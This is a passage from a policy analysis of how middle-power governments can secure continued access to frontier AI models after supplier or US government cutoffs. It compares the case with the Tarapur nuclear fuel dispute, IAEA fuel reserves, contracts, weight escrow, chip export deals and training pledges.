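Carter wanted good relations with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. He also had to consider the used fuel at Tarapur, which contained more than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium and was India's main leverage over the United States. India said it would honour its promises about that fuel only while American deliveries continued. Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor who testified against the shipments, called the plutonium a hostage and India's position blackmail.

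In October 1982, Foreign Minister P. V. Narasimha Rao told India's upper house that only one of two American uranium shipments for the Tarapur plant had arrived. In the debate, printed as Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear Fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982), he argued that an American law passed in 1978 could not change an agreement signed in 1963. The Americans had replied that Congress would not accept this, and no court settled the matter. In July 1982 Washington proposed that France supply the uranium instead, with the 1963 terms otherwise unchanged. India agreed, but France then asked for inspections to continue after the agreement expired in 1993, which India rejected. French fuel reached India in May 1983, about ten months after the American proposal. France stopped supplying in 1993, and India later bought from China and Russia.

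India kept its reactors fuelled because enriched uranium from one country works as well as uranium from another, and because it had some stock to use while it negotiated. A member of the upper house cited the prime minister's estimate that the fuel would last until 1984. A government that loses a frontier model overnight has less time to find a substitute, and the substitute will behave differently.

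### The committee that could not define a reliable buyer

In June 1980, while Congress was considering the Tarapur shipments, the IAEA's Board of Governors set up a Committee on Assurances of Supply to consider how countries could count on long-term supplies of nuclear fuel and equipment, on terms that also guarded against the spread of nuclear weapons. *Preparation of the Conference* (United Nations, 1982) describes the committee's first two years. Some fifty governments attended and tried to decide by consensus. One working group drafted general principles, while another started from a Yugoslav proposal and worked on emergency mechanisms for a country whose supply had stopped. By spring 1982 the committee reported "substantial progress" and good prospects for an agreed text.

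It broke up in 1987 without one. The IAEA expert-group report *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005) reviews this and similar efforts of the period. They failed mainly because governments could not agree on the commitments a country had to make to qualify. Interest also faded as countries ordered fewer reactors and worried less about fuel. The disagreement over commitments resembled the Tarapur dispute, in which India wanted fuel on the terms it had signed and the United States wanted to be able to add terms after a shock such as the 1974 test. An emergency mechanism cannot start until someone decides whether the buyer or the supplier broke the agreement.

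### Fuel reserves in Russia and Kazakhstan

Two reserves of enriched uranium for power reactors now exist for countries that lose their supply for political reasons.

| | Angarsk, Russia | Oskemen, Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | 120 tonnes | 90 tonnes |
| Roughly enough for | two full loadings of a large reactor | one full loading |
| Fully stocked | 2010 | 2019 |
| Owner | Russia, until it releases the fuel | IAEA |
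| Who paid | Russia | donors, about $150 million |
| Known withdrawals | none | none |

Most of the money for the Kazakh reserve came from the United States, the European Union and the investor Warren Buffett, who gave $50 million through an American charity. The United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Norway also contributed, and Kazakhstan provides the site. The Congressional Research Service's *Managing the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2011) lists related schemes, including a separate American fuel reserve.

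The Russian and Kazakh fuel reserves have similar release conditions. A country must have lost its supply for reasons that are neither commercial nor technical, and it must have accepted IAEA inspections of all its peaceful nuclear activities. For the Kazakh reserve, it must also show that it cannot buy fuel elsewhere. The IAEA's director general applies the criteria, which the board approved in advance, and the buyer pays the market price. Russia promised beforehand to issue the export licences for its reserve. Fuel from Kazakhstan has to cross Russia or China to reach a port, so the IAEA signed transit agreements with both.

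India could not have used either reserve in 1980, because it refused inspections at some sites. The reserves protect countries that already meet the suppliers' main demand, but those countries rarely lose supply and have other sellers. According to the IAEA's experts, one Finnish power station bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies over two years. Nobody has tested the reserves, so it is hard to tell whether they have deterred any supplier from cutting off a customer.

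Several governments could copy the idea for AI by sharing a cluster of chips, stocked with the best open-weight models and reserved for members that lose access. A shared reserve can be small if members need it at different times. But the June 2026 order covered every foreign national at once, so all members would have needed the cluster in the same week. Uranium also keeps for decades, while the stored models would need replacing every few months.

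### When the firm stops and when its government does

Leicht's *Import Imperatives* distinguishes three dangers for a country that imports AI: suppliers may raise prices, ration capacity, or cut the country off. Competition between suppliers helps with prices, and having data centres in different places helps against rationing. Leicht concedes that no country can fully avoid the risk of a cutoff, because running an economy entirely on its own models and chips would be too expensive in normal times.

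The remedy also depends on who decides to cut off access. A firm may drop a customer to save computing power, retire an old model, or leave a market because of its regulations. A contract can make each of these expensive for the firm. The June order, however, came from the Commerce Department, which had signed no contract with Anthropic's customers. *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (News Times, 2026, carrying a Bloomberg report) says the letter applied "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties. A compensation clause will not persuade executives to risk prosecution.

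Woodward and Rogoyski report that customers who used the two models through the major cloud platforms lost access at the same time as direct customers, because the order bound the developer.

### What a contract with the firm can achieve

A notice period gives the buyer time to switch models. Ninety days is enough to test another model and adapt software to it, if the contract also lets the buyer take its data, settings and any examples it used to customise the old model. Notice works well against model retirements and price rises, which firms plan months ahead.

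Compensation has to exceed what the firm gains by breaking its promise. Suppose a government pays $100 million a year for reserved capacity and another customer offers $140 million for the same chips. If the contract only refunds the fee, the firm earns $40 million more by dropping the government. Keeping the promise is more profitable only if the firm would owe more than $40 million on top of the refund. Rival offers rise during a chip shortage, so a fixed sum agreed before the shortage may be too small. A payment tied to the current market price of computing power would rise with them.

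Firms can also ration access without openly breaking the contract, by slowing responses or blaming a shortage. A buyer can guard against this by writing a minimum speed into the contract and measuring it every day.

Commercial contracts normally excuse a supplier that stops service because the law requires it. The parties can instead agree that the supplier must compensate the customer even when the supplier's government orders the cutoff. The supplier would charge for taking on that risk, and it might refuse, since a worldwide order would make it compensate every customer with such a clause at once. The compensation could pay for a replacement, but it would not restore access to the model.

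Arbitration gives both sides a neutral panel instead of the firm's home courts, and more than 170 countries have agreed to enforce arbitration awards. But it takes months or years, and a panel can usually award only money. After years of litigation and arbitration in Iran's dispute over Eurodif, France agreed in 1991 to repay the loan with interest instead of delivering uranium. A panel set up under a contract with Anthropic also cannot order the Commerce Department to issue a licence, because the department never agreed to arbitration.

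### What the supplier's government can promise

Only the supplier's government can promise not to order a cutoff of access, or to take longer before ordering one. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend asking for published criteria, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies, as in agreements on energy and defence supplies.

The United States treated India better in 1980 than it treated Anthropic's customers in June 2026. The 1978 law was public, gave two years' warning, and let the president and Congress review a refusal. In 2026 the Commerce Department acted alone. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). Letters of this kind are not normally public, according to Just Security, and this one became known because Anthropic announced it and Bloomberg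 obtained a copy. An allied government could ask that Commerce notify the State Department before sending any such letter. This would be a small concession for Washington and might stop an order that officials had not thought through.

A wind-down period would be worth more, and the Commerce Department has allowed one before. When it restricted American exports to the Chinese company Huawei in May 2019, it issued a 90-day licence within days so that existing networks and phones could still get updates. It renewed the licence several times, until August 2020. A government might ask for a similar standing licence for its hospitals and power grid. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter of 26 June 2026 let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex. An ally could negotiate to have its agencies included on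 such a list before the next order.

American officials have a serious objection to a 90-day delay, which is that after a bypass like the one in June, attackers with foreign accounts could keep using the opening until the delay ended. That is a reason to exempt a short list of vetted agencies instead of whole countries, and to let the government suspend access at once if it must justify the suspension within a week or so.

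Tarapur shows how such a promise can fail even when both governments have signed it. In American courts, a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty, although the United States still owes the other country what it promised. India sought stronger protection in its 2008 nuclear agreement with the United States. Washington agreed to support an Indian fuel reserve large enough to last the lifetime of the reactors, which the 1963 text had ruled out. If supply stopped, the two governments would ask France, Russia and Britain to help. President George W. Bush then told Congress that these commitments were political, not legally binding. India still had the reserve to fall back on, which depends less on what a future Congress decides.

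### Using several suppliers

Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different producer countries, with an open-weight model behind them. How much this helps depends on whether the suppliers would fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that each American firm has a 5 per cent chance a year of dropping a customer for its own reasons, and that Washington has a 5 per cent chance of stopping all American firms. With one supplier the yearly risk of losing everything is

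1 − 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 9.8 per cent.

With two it is

1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.05) ≈ 5.2 per cent.

A third American supplier brings it only to 5.0 per cent, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from Washington.

In June 2026 a second American supplier would have helped, since the order named only Anthropic's two newest models. But two weeks later OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request, so customers who had switched to OpenAI could not get its newest model either. A Chinese service would spread the political risk, but it would send the user's data to China, and the buyer might lose Washington's trust.

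Tarapur also shows the danger of exclusivity. India had promised to use only American fuel there, so it needed the American government's consent before France could supply fuel instead. A country that accepts a discount for sending all its public-sector work to one AI firm puts itself in a similar position. Even without exclusivity, switching takes preparation, because instructions and software tuned to one model often work less well on another.

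### Running the model on local machines

A data centre on the buyer's territory keeps data under local law and protects against a broken cable. The host government can also reserve some of the machines by contract, which makes rationing harder. None of this stops an order like the one of 12 June. Mayer Brown notes that the order required a licence for any "transfer (in-country)" as well as for exports, so it also covered giving the models to a new user within the same foreign country.

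The supplier can enforce such an order from a distance because it holds the keys to the encrypted weights. Each time a machine starts, its chip requests the key from the supplier's server, which sends it only after verifying that the chip is running approved software. If the supplier stops sending keys, the machines can no longer run the model after their next restart or once their current key expires.

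A system that the customer runs without an internet connection, such as the one Google sells for Gemini, would probably keep working after a cutoff until its licence ran out. It is unclear whether the customer could lawfully keep using it. Harvard Law Review calls it an unsettled question whether a firm "exports" anything when its model answers a foreign user's prompt, and the question is even harder when the machine is already in Singapore. A disconnected system also gets no new versions, so it would lag behind newer models within a year.

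### Putting the weights in escrow

Escrow protects well against a firm going bankrupt or abandoning a market, because a neutral party already holds a copy of the weights. How well it protects against a government order depends on where the copy is and who can unlock it.

One way to share control is to split the decryption key into five parts, any three of which unlock the weights, but no division gives both the United States and the middle power the final say. If Americans hold three parts, an American order can block the release, because the other two are not enough. If they hold only two, the other holders can unlock the model without Washington's agreement. Washington would therefore probably refuse to license the export of the weights on those terms, and would threaten the foreign holders with penalties for releasing them.

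The trigger is also hard to set. A contract that released the weights after fourteen days without access would have given the buyer Fable 5 on 26 June 2026, four days before Commerce withdrew the controls. An eighteen-day interruption would have led to a permanent transfer. A better design would have the neutral party run the model for the buyer and shut it down when normal service returned. The buyer would never hold the weights, but the neutral party would need enough chips, skilled staff and current copies of the software that runs the model.

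### Why suppliers do not want weights abroad

Leicht points out that many countries have not begun to secure their data centres against model theft. The weights of Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, fit on one ordinary hard disk. A thief can copy them without the owner noticing and, unlike with stolen uranium, can then make any number of further copies.

Engineers can make theft over the network slow. Suppose 64 chips run at DeepSeek's rate of 1,070 tokens a second each, and each token takes about four bytes to send. The answers then need

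64 × 1,070 × 4 ≈ 270,000 bytes a second.

If the outgoing line carries no more than that, stealing 1.56 terabytes through it would take

1.56 trillion ÷ 270,000 ≈ 5.8 million seconds, or about 67 days,

and the thief would have to take up the whole line, which the operators would notice. The limit does nothing against an employee who walks out with a disk, or against a host government that seizes the building.

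Handing over a copy of a model protects the buyer from a cutoff, but it also means the supplier can no longer repair that copy on its own. Anthropic was able to apply the filter it trained after the June order to every user of Fable 5 at once. If twenty governments had held their own copies, each would have had to install the filter, and some might have declined because it also blocks harmless requests.

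A supplier might instead deposit an older model that downloadable models already match, so that a leak would add little danger. The buyer would get a fallback from a developer it already trusts, and its software would need little adapting. Someone defending a power grid would still be using a model several months out of date, but many ministries would find an older Claude or GPT acceptable for a few weeks.

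### Power supplied only while access continues

Leicht proposes a trade that leaves the model weights with the supplier. A country offers an American cloud company cheap electricity, or just a grid connection, for a large data centre in return for a contractual guarantee of frontier access. If the company breaks the guarantee, the country withdraws the power, leaving the company with a building it cannot use. If Washington forces the cutoff, it faces angry American companies that want the income from their foreign sites.

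The size of the threat depends on what the country withdraws. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at nearly $40 billion. If its value falls evenly over five years, each idle day wastes

$40 billion ÷ 1,825 days ≈ $22 million,

or about $395 million over the eighteen days of the June controls. Taking away a discount is much weaker. At $20 per megawatt-hour, one gigawatt running all day saves the firm

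24,000 megawatt-hours × $20 = $480,000,

which comes to less than $9 million over the same period.

A firm that could lose $22 million a day will think hard before giving the country's capacity to someone else. It will also ask for an exemption when its own government orders the cutoff, and without one it may build elsewhere. Leicht accepts that the country would have to offer investors enough to make up for their risk. If Commerce forbids Anthropic to serve foreigners, switching off a data centre owned by Amazon or Microsoft would punish a company that had no part in the decision. It would also cut off computing for every local bank and hospital that uses the site.

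The pressure on Washington is harder to judge. Anthropic already had strong reasons to protest in June 2026, and the order still took effect, although the government withdrew it in under three weeks. American owners of idle foreign data centres would add to such protests and might shorten a cutoff, but they would probably not prevent one in an emergency that officials considered grave. Washington could also refuse chip licences for any site whose contract contains such a clause.

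The clause allowing a government to cut the power has to be in the original contract. Without it, a government that does so may face arbitration, because many investment treaties protect foreign owners from this kind of treatment.

### Shares in the developer

Forethought suggests that a country could buy shares in a developer in return for an access guarantee. The guarantee would protect the country, and the shares would add little. An investor with a large enough stake for a board seat might learn early that the firm plans to ration capacity. But directors must serve the company as a whole, so a Norwegian or Emirati nominee could not make the firm keep an unprofitable promise.

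Shares in the developer are a poor hedge against a government cutoff. An order that forbids foreign sales also reduces the developer's income, so the shares would probably lose value just when the country lost the model. To offset the loss, a fund would do better to hold shares in companies that gain from a cutoff, such as cloud firms in other countries that rent out chips for open-weight models.

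### The June order against three arrangements

The table compares what three foreign users would have kept between the evening of 12 June and 30 June 2026 if each had relied on Anthropic's Fable 5.

| | Fable 5 | Data and machines | Ordinary office work | Finding software flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API only | lost within hours | data accessible, no machines | older Claude models or another firm, after some delay | a weaker model |
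| Closed weights on local machines, keys with the supplier | lost when the keys lapsed | both stayed in the country | as for the API user, or an open model on the idle chips if the contract allowed it | a weaker model |
| API with a tested open-weight standby | lost within hours | both stayed in the country | continued on the standby | a weaker model that no supplier could switch off |

The API user's loss was serious but limited, because the order lasted eighteen days, twelve of them working days, and did not cover Anthropic's older models. Woodward and Rogoyski mention businesses that had built the new models into their operations and had to stop in the middle of tasks. A ministry that used Fable 5 to draft letters would have recovered in a day or two. One that used software agents to handle benefit claims might have needed weeks, and it could not have known that the order would last less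 than three weeks.

The user with local machines would have paid far more and gained little unless the contract allowed it to run other models on them. This is a modest request, because it reveals none of the supplier's secrets. If the user had run the system itself, without needing outside keys, it might have kept Fable 5 throughout, along with the flaw that prompted the order.

The open-weight standby would have kept the most work going for the least money. Take a million civil servants who each use 10,000 tokens a day, all within the same eight hours. At DeepSeek's rate they need about 325 chips:

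1,000,000 × 10,000 ÷ 28,800 seconds ÷ 1,070 ≈ 325.

At $30,000 to $50,000 each, the chips cost $10 million to $16 million. Spread over five years, that is $2 to $3.25 per civil servant per year, excluding electricity and staff. A larger model would cost several times more. The standby would not support a workforce of software agents. It works only if the model weights are already on the machines and staff have practised switching to it, which is why Woodward and Rogoyski recommend regular tests.

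In June 2026, no backup model came close to Mythos for organisations with early access, such as a power company looking for flaws in its control systems. Those that lost access kept only the list of flaws they had already found and the patches they had installed. Such organisations should therefore use the restricted model on their most critical systems first and store the results outside the supplier's service every day.

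## Judging the conditions attached to access

A supplier that promises dependable access will want something in return. Some of its conditions protect it against theft or attack, and a buyer should usually accept those. Conditions that just help the supplier's companies or diplomats are worth accepting only in exchange for concessions. Most of the conditions governments have published concern chips, which a country needs to run any model at home.

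### The Gulf chip deals

On 23 November 2026 the United States agreed to let Qatar buy up to 300,000 advanced AI chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies run in Qatar, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's current name for advanced AI.) Qatar accepted rules on physical and remote access to the chips, and "know your customer" checks, in which data centres verify who rents their machines. Commerce's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), will monitor compliance.

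Qatar gives up little capacity by leaving two-thirds of the chips to American operators. At the rate DeepSeek reported in 2025, QAI's share alone could produce

100,000 × 1,070 × 86,400 ≈ 9.2 trillion tokens a day,

or three million a day for every person in the country. The American share is partly a security measure, since BIS can punish an American company more easily than a Qatari one, but it also gives those companies the income from most of the machines.

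The announcement covers chips but not models, so an order like the one of June 2026 could cut off access to Claude or GPT in Doha, leaving QAI with open-weight models. Because the chip commitment is worded as "up to", Commerce could also approve fewer chips without breaking it.

US approvals of chip exports to the United Arab Emirates have lagged far behind the amounts first reported. Press reports of the country's May 2025 understanding with Washington mentioned up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them (up to 100,000) for the Emirati company G42. The Emirates also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each for G42 and for Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company.

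### The November rule on data centres abroad

Chinese companies that cannot buy the best American chips have been able to rent them in other countries. American export rules did not stop this until November 2026, as the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a rule to close this route on 15 November, and it took effect four days later.

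The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, if the seller knows that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. For the 16-bit numbers common in training, the threshold comes to

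12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations a second,

or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If training used 40 per cent of that speed, a run of 10^26 operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, would take

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 7.5 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or more than ten years.

The same chips could serve around seven million people, each using 10,000 tokens a day. The threshold therefore fits the rule's declared purpose, which is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models. It still leaves them room to run ordinary services. An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting work among linked sites, because BIS adds their capacity together. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

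A second, stricter part of the rule requires a licence to sell advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer has an American parent company and the exporter reports the sale. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Lutnick judged these countries to pose a "higher-than-normal risk" of passing chips on. A Malaysian data-centre firm therefore needs a licence for chips that an American-owned competitor in Malaysia can buy without one.

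Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, told Bloomberg that the rule would reduce demand for AI computing in South-East Asia's data centres, and that Malaysia could suffer most. Park (2026), who reports his remarks in the Korean news outlet iNews24, adds that Malaysia was already considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of advanced chips. If American officials trusted that supervision, Malaysia could offer inspections under the law in exchange for the exemption that American companies get.

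The five governments have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the rule. Washington has retreated before, when it dropped a draft earlier in 2026 that would have put new burdens on close allies buying chips. A former official quoted in Freifeld's *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* attributed the withdrawal to disagreement within the administration.

The rule helps buyers in one way, by formally abolishing the unenforced January 2025 control on exporting model weights. A developer that wanted to place weights in escrow abroad would face one fewer published restriction, although Commerce could still forbid the export by letter.

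### What the American and Chinese blocs offer

Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain pact, began in December 2025 and by June 2026 had 24 member countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Bean calls it the best-placed grouping of its kind, but lists the common complaints that it is not binding, centres on the United States, and leaves out Canada and Mexico. In June, 35 economies also signed an American statement on AI, which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation.

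Members can share in investment projects. The State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times, a small outlet, searched public spending records for *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) but could not establish how much of the money Congress had approved or the department had spent.

On 15 November ten members, including India, Japan, Qatar, Singapore and Britain, signed the San Francisco Declaration. They agreed on a common way to identify sensitive technologies and infrastructure, and called for stronger enforcement of national rules that protect them. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists five proposed working groups. The one closest to the issue of access will cover the adoption of AI across the economy. Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's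 science ministry, dismisses the signatories as an "exclusive small circle" in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026).

Signing did not reliably improve a country's treatment. Qatar got its chip deal eight days after signing, but BIS announced its licence requirement for Singapore on the day Singapore signed. The State Department runs Pax Silica, while BIS attributed the chip rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. A buyer that makes concessions to one part of the American government should therefore get the others to commit too.

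The draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August would make membership in Pax Silica more demanding. It is addressed to the 35 signatories of the June statement and describes joining as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment" (Martina 2026, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*). The letter doesn't name China, but an American official told Reuters that countries "can't have it both ways". At the time, only Kazakhstan was known to have joined both Pax Silica and the Chinese alternative.

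That alternative is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which President Xi Jinping launched in July 2026. China had proposed it a year earlier, offering to share its experience and products with developing countries. Xi used the launch to promote China's open-weight models, which anyone can download without joining. Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to its leading models, and membership would be worth more if it exempted members from them. China has an advantage with governments that resent American demands, but the political scientist Dylan Loh notes in NTU's *China and US push Southeast Asia over their AI blocs* (2026) that both powers now press Southeast Asia more openly.

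Washington also promotes complete packages of American technology through the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created in July 2025 for consortia that sell chips, cloud services, models, security and applications together. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) sets out the terms. American-made parts should account for at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value, and companies under American majority ownership and control must supply the models. Consortia can include foreign firms, but not Chinese firms or Chinese open-weight models.

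### Which conditions answer a real risk

The table sorts these demands, and those that developers make of their own customers, by purpose.

| Purpose | Example | How the supplier checks | Main cost to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security against theft | Gulf deals, November rule | BIS monitoring, customer records | foreign oversight, lost Chinese customers |
| Limits on misuse | vetting for Mythos 5.2 | identity checks, usage logs | exposure of sensitive work |
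| Bans on distillation | developers' terms of service | patterns of use across accounts | fewer ways to train local models |
| Investment | Emirati promise to finance American data centres | money spent, sites built | capital that could go elsewhere |
| Political alignment | June statement, draft letter | public positions, membership lists | freedom to regulate, relations with China |
| Exclusivity | AI Exports Program | origin of hardware, ownership of models | a weaker fallback |

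Suppliers have good evidence for their security concerns. American policymakers are scrutinising Alice Huang of the Chinese company Megaspeed as a potential asset of the Chinese government. Johnson cites reports that she helped broker $12 billion of chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Customer checks directly address the risk of chips being diverted, so a buyer should accept them and bargain over who carries them out and who sees the records. The buyer can also point to BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule that opened a way to sell certain chips to China, subject to customer checks and testing by outside laboratories. A friendly state can fairly ask why checks that are enough for some sales to China should not be enough for sales to it.

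Vetting also addresses a real danger of misuse. But a cybersecurity agency's requests reveal which of its systems are vulnerable, and by default Anthropic keeps that data for thirty days where American courts can order its disclosure. The agency could ask that the data be stored in its own country and that Anthropic inspect it only after an alarm about possible misuse. Anthropic would then be less able to spot abuse spread over several customers, so it might agree only for a few well-known agencies.

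**Distillation.** Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the White House accused Chinese groups of copying American models on an industrial scale, and that American companies suspected thousands of fake accounts were involved. A ministry that signs in under its own name is unlikely to be doing this. It may, however, want to train a small model in its national language on a strong model's answers, and the leading developers' usual terms forbid using outputs to build competing models. Limiting the volume of outputs and banning sale of the small model would protect the developer's income without blocking the project.

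**Investment** does nothing for security, but it can ease a shortage of computing power if it pays for data centres that would not otherwise be built. The US Commerce Department presented the Qatar deal as a follow-up to an economic partnership of May 2025 worth at least $1.2 trillion, more than five times Qatar's annual output. That total mixes purchases, investment and amounts that are only hoped for, so nobody could say how large a shortfall would justify withholding chips. A buyer would do better to tie a stated investment to a stated number of licences and pay in stages as the licences arrive.

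**Alignment.** The American official who defended the draft letter doubted that a country could be a credible partner in one technology system while joining a rival one. His concern is reasonable when partners share secrets or enforce export controls together. But Kazakhstan's seat in a Chinese organisation is weak evidence of whether chips leak from the country, and its customs records would be much better evidence. A promise to avoid strict regulation doesn't protect anyone from theft or attack. It would mainly save AI companies money, and it could make it harder for a government to require testing as a condition of selling in its market.

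Aligning with Washington can also provoke opposition at home. Tens of thousands of Filipinos protested against a planned Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields (Maxwell, *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*, 2026). The political analyst Ian Bremmer calls Pax Silica overdue but doubts that governments should have to base their choice on Trump's policies, which may not have "staying power" (GZERO Media, *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?*, 2026). His doubt is a good reason for middle powers to agree to consult Washington before joining a rival body, but to refuse a permanent ban on joining one.

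An exclusivity condition that bars Chinese companies from running a data centre addresses a real concern, because operators can copy the data that passes through their machines. A Chinese open-weight model running on the buyer's own machines sends nothing to China unless someone connects it to an outside network. The model could still contain hidden faults, but that is a stronger reason to keep it out of power stations than to ban it entirely.

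A country that accepted the ban on Chinese models would lose about 84 days of progress in its fallback for general work. That is how far Amazon's Ergo, which an American package could include, trailed the best Chinese open-weight model at the start of December 2026. As GPPi describes them, the programme's terms govern what a consortium sells. A buyer should get written confirmation that they do not extend to the buyer's other machines.

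### The Emirati nuclear pledge

The Emirates accepted a much heavier condition in 2009 to get American nuclear cooperation. It agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel on its territory, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids neither, and wrote the ban into its own law. It also accepted IAEA inspections that reach beyond declared sites. The United States may end cooperation if the Emirates breaks the pledge.

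In return, American companies could sell reactor technology to the Emirates. A South Korean consortium won the contract for four reactors at Barakah in December 2009 and needed American licences because its design used American technology. The US Export-Import Bank lent $2 billion. The first reactor joined the grid in 2020, and the four now generate about a quarter of the country's electricity.

The pledge did not make the Emirates dependent on American fuel. In 2012 the country signed contracts worth about $3 billion with six companies, including French and Russian ones. A state that gave up training its own models would have a much narrower choice, since all the leading closed models come from companies that the US government can order to cut off access.

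The Emirates also asked what would happen if a neighbour got a better deal. Under the agreement, American terms for the Emirates must be no less favourable than those for any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons. If one of those states gets better terms, Washington must disclose them, as far as American law and the other agreement allow, and consult the Emirates about amending their agreement, but it does not have to amend it.

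In 2015 world powers accepted limited Iranian enrichment. Afterward, Ed Royce, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the Emirati ambassador had told him the UAE no longer felt bound by its pledge. The Emirati embassy replied that its formal position had not changed. The clause did not obviously apply, because Iran's deal was not a cooperation agreement with the United States.

Saudi Arabia is a more direct test. It has long refused to renounce enrichment, and in January 2025 its energy minister said the kingdom would enrich uranium and sell it. That November the United States and Saudi Arabia declared their negotiations complete, but The Foreign Service Journal (2026) still listed nuclear cooperation as an unresolved Saudi priority. In February 2026 the Associated Press reported, citing documents sent to Congress, that the proposed agreement could allow some Saudi enrichment.

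An agreement on those lines would let the Emirates invoke its clause and would reward Saudi Arabia for holding out. But the Emirates has had nuclear electricity since 2020, while Saudi Arabia still has no power reactor. A similar delay would do more harm in AI, because a model that arrives ten years late is of little use.

A stronger clause would automatically give a country any better terms its supplier offers another. The Emirates could then use the Qatar deal to ask that a third of its chips go to national companies, instead of the reported fifth. Suppliers have a reason to resist, since one generous offer would apply to every country with the clause, and they might make fewer such offers.

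### What a no-frontier-training pledge would need

An equivalent AI pledge would commit a state not to train frontier models in return for guaranteed access to them. Enrichment is a single industrial process that needs its own plant, so the Emirates could give up the plant and keep the reactors. A state cannot give up AI chips in the same way, because the chips that train a model also run it. QAI's 100,000 chips, if each matched an H100, would need only

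10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days,

to pass California's threshold. A country with enough chips for a workforce of AI agents would always be about a month's computation away from a prohibited run, though it would still need the data and the engineers.

A limit on the number of training operations is the easiest definition to check, but the two sides would disagree about how it should change. If the supplier fears dangerous abilities, the limit has to fall as training methods improve. Halving it every eight months would take it from 10^26 to 1.25 × 10^25 operations after two years. If the supplier fears a commercial rival, the limit can rise with the leading models. Growing 2.4 times a year, as the cost of leading runs has, it would reach about 5.8 × 10^26 over the same two years, about 46 times the falling limit. A buyer could therefore learn a good deal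 about the supplier's motive by asking whether the limit should rise or fall.

Counting operations also misses states that build on someone else's model. A ministry could download GLM-5.3, which can already build working exploits, and train it further with little computation. The pledge would have to state whether further training and distillation count. A ban on all further training of open-weight models would also stop harmless work on national languages or factory robots.

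Pledges also differ in whom they bind. The 2009 pledge covered activities on Emirati territory. An AI pledge with the same scope would apply to private companies, which would be a serious matter for France or Canada. It would also need to specify whether the state could join a multinational project abroad. A ban on financing frontier training anywhere would apply to Abu Dhabi's MGX, which owns a stake in OpenAI.

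Inspectors could use export records to count chips and compare the total with declared data centres. A site with 100,000 chips draws 130 to 180 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a power company. But electricity use alone does not distinguish training from heavy use of existing models. During a large training run, thousands of chips exchange data for weeks, whereas most user requests each occupy only a small group of chips. Inspectors could look for this difference in network traffic records, but would need protections for companies' secrets. They would also need foreign cloud companies to report large rentals by the state, and a way to detect one run spread over several sites. No agency does this today. BIS could do part of it under the Gulf deals, but a buyer would have reason to prefer inspectors who did not work for its supplier.

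Finally, the pledge should end if access does, for example after thirty days without service. Even then, a country that has dispersed its engineers would need years to build models above the limit. It would therefore have to keep a team working on models below the limit, and the agreement should say that the supplier may not object to that.

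## Testing whether a bargain lowers the incentive to build

How much a supplier should offer for a pledge not to build depends on how strongly the buyer wanted its own model in the first place. A sovereign model, which a state trains and runs under its own control, works partly as insurance. The state pays for it every year, and the model proves its worth when a supplier cuts the state off. Building pays when

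p(L − L′) + b > c.

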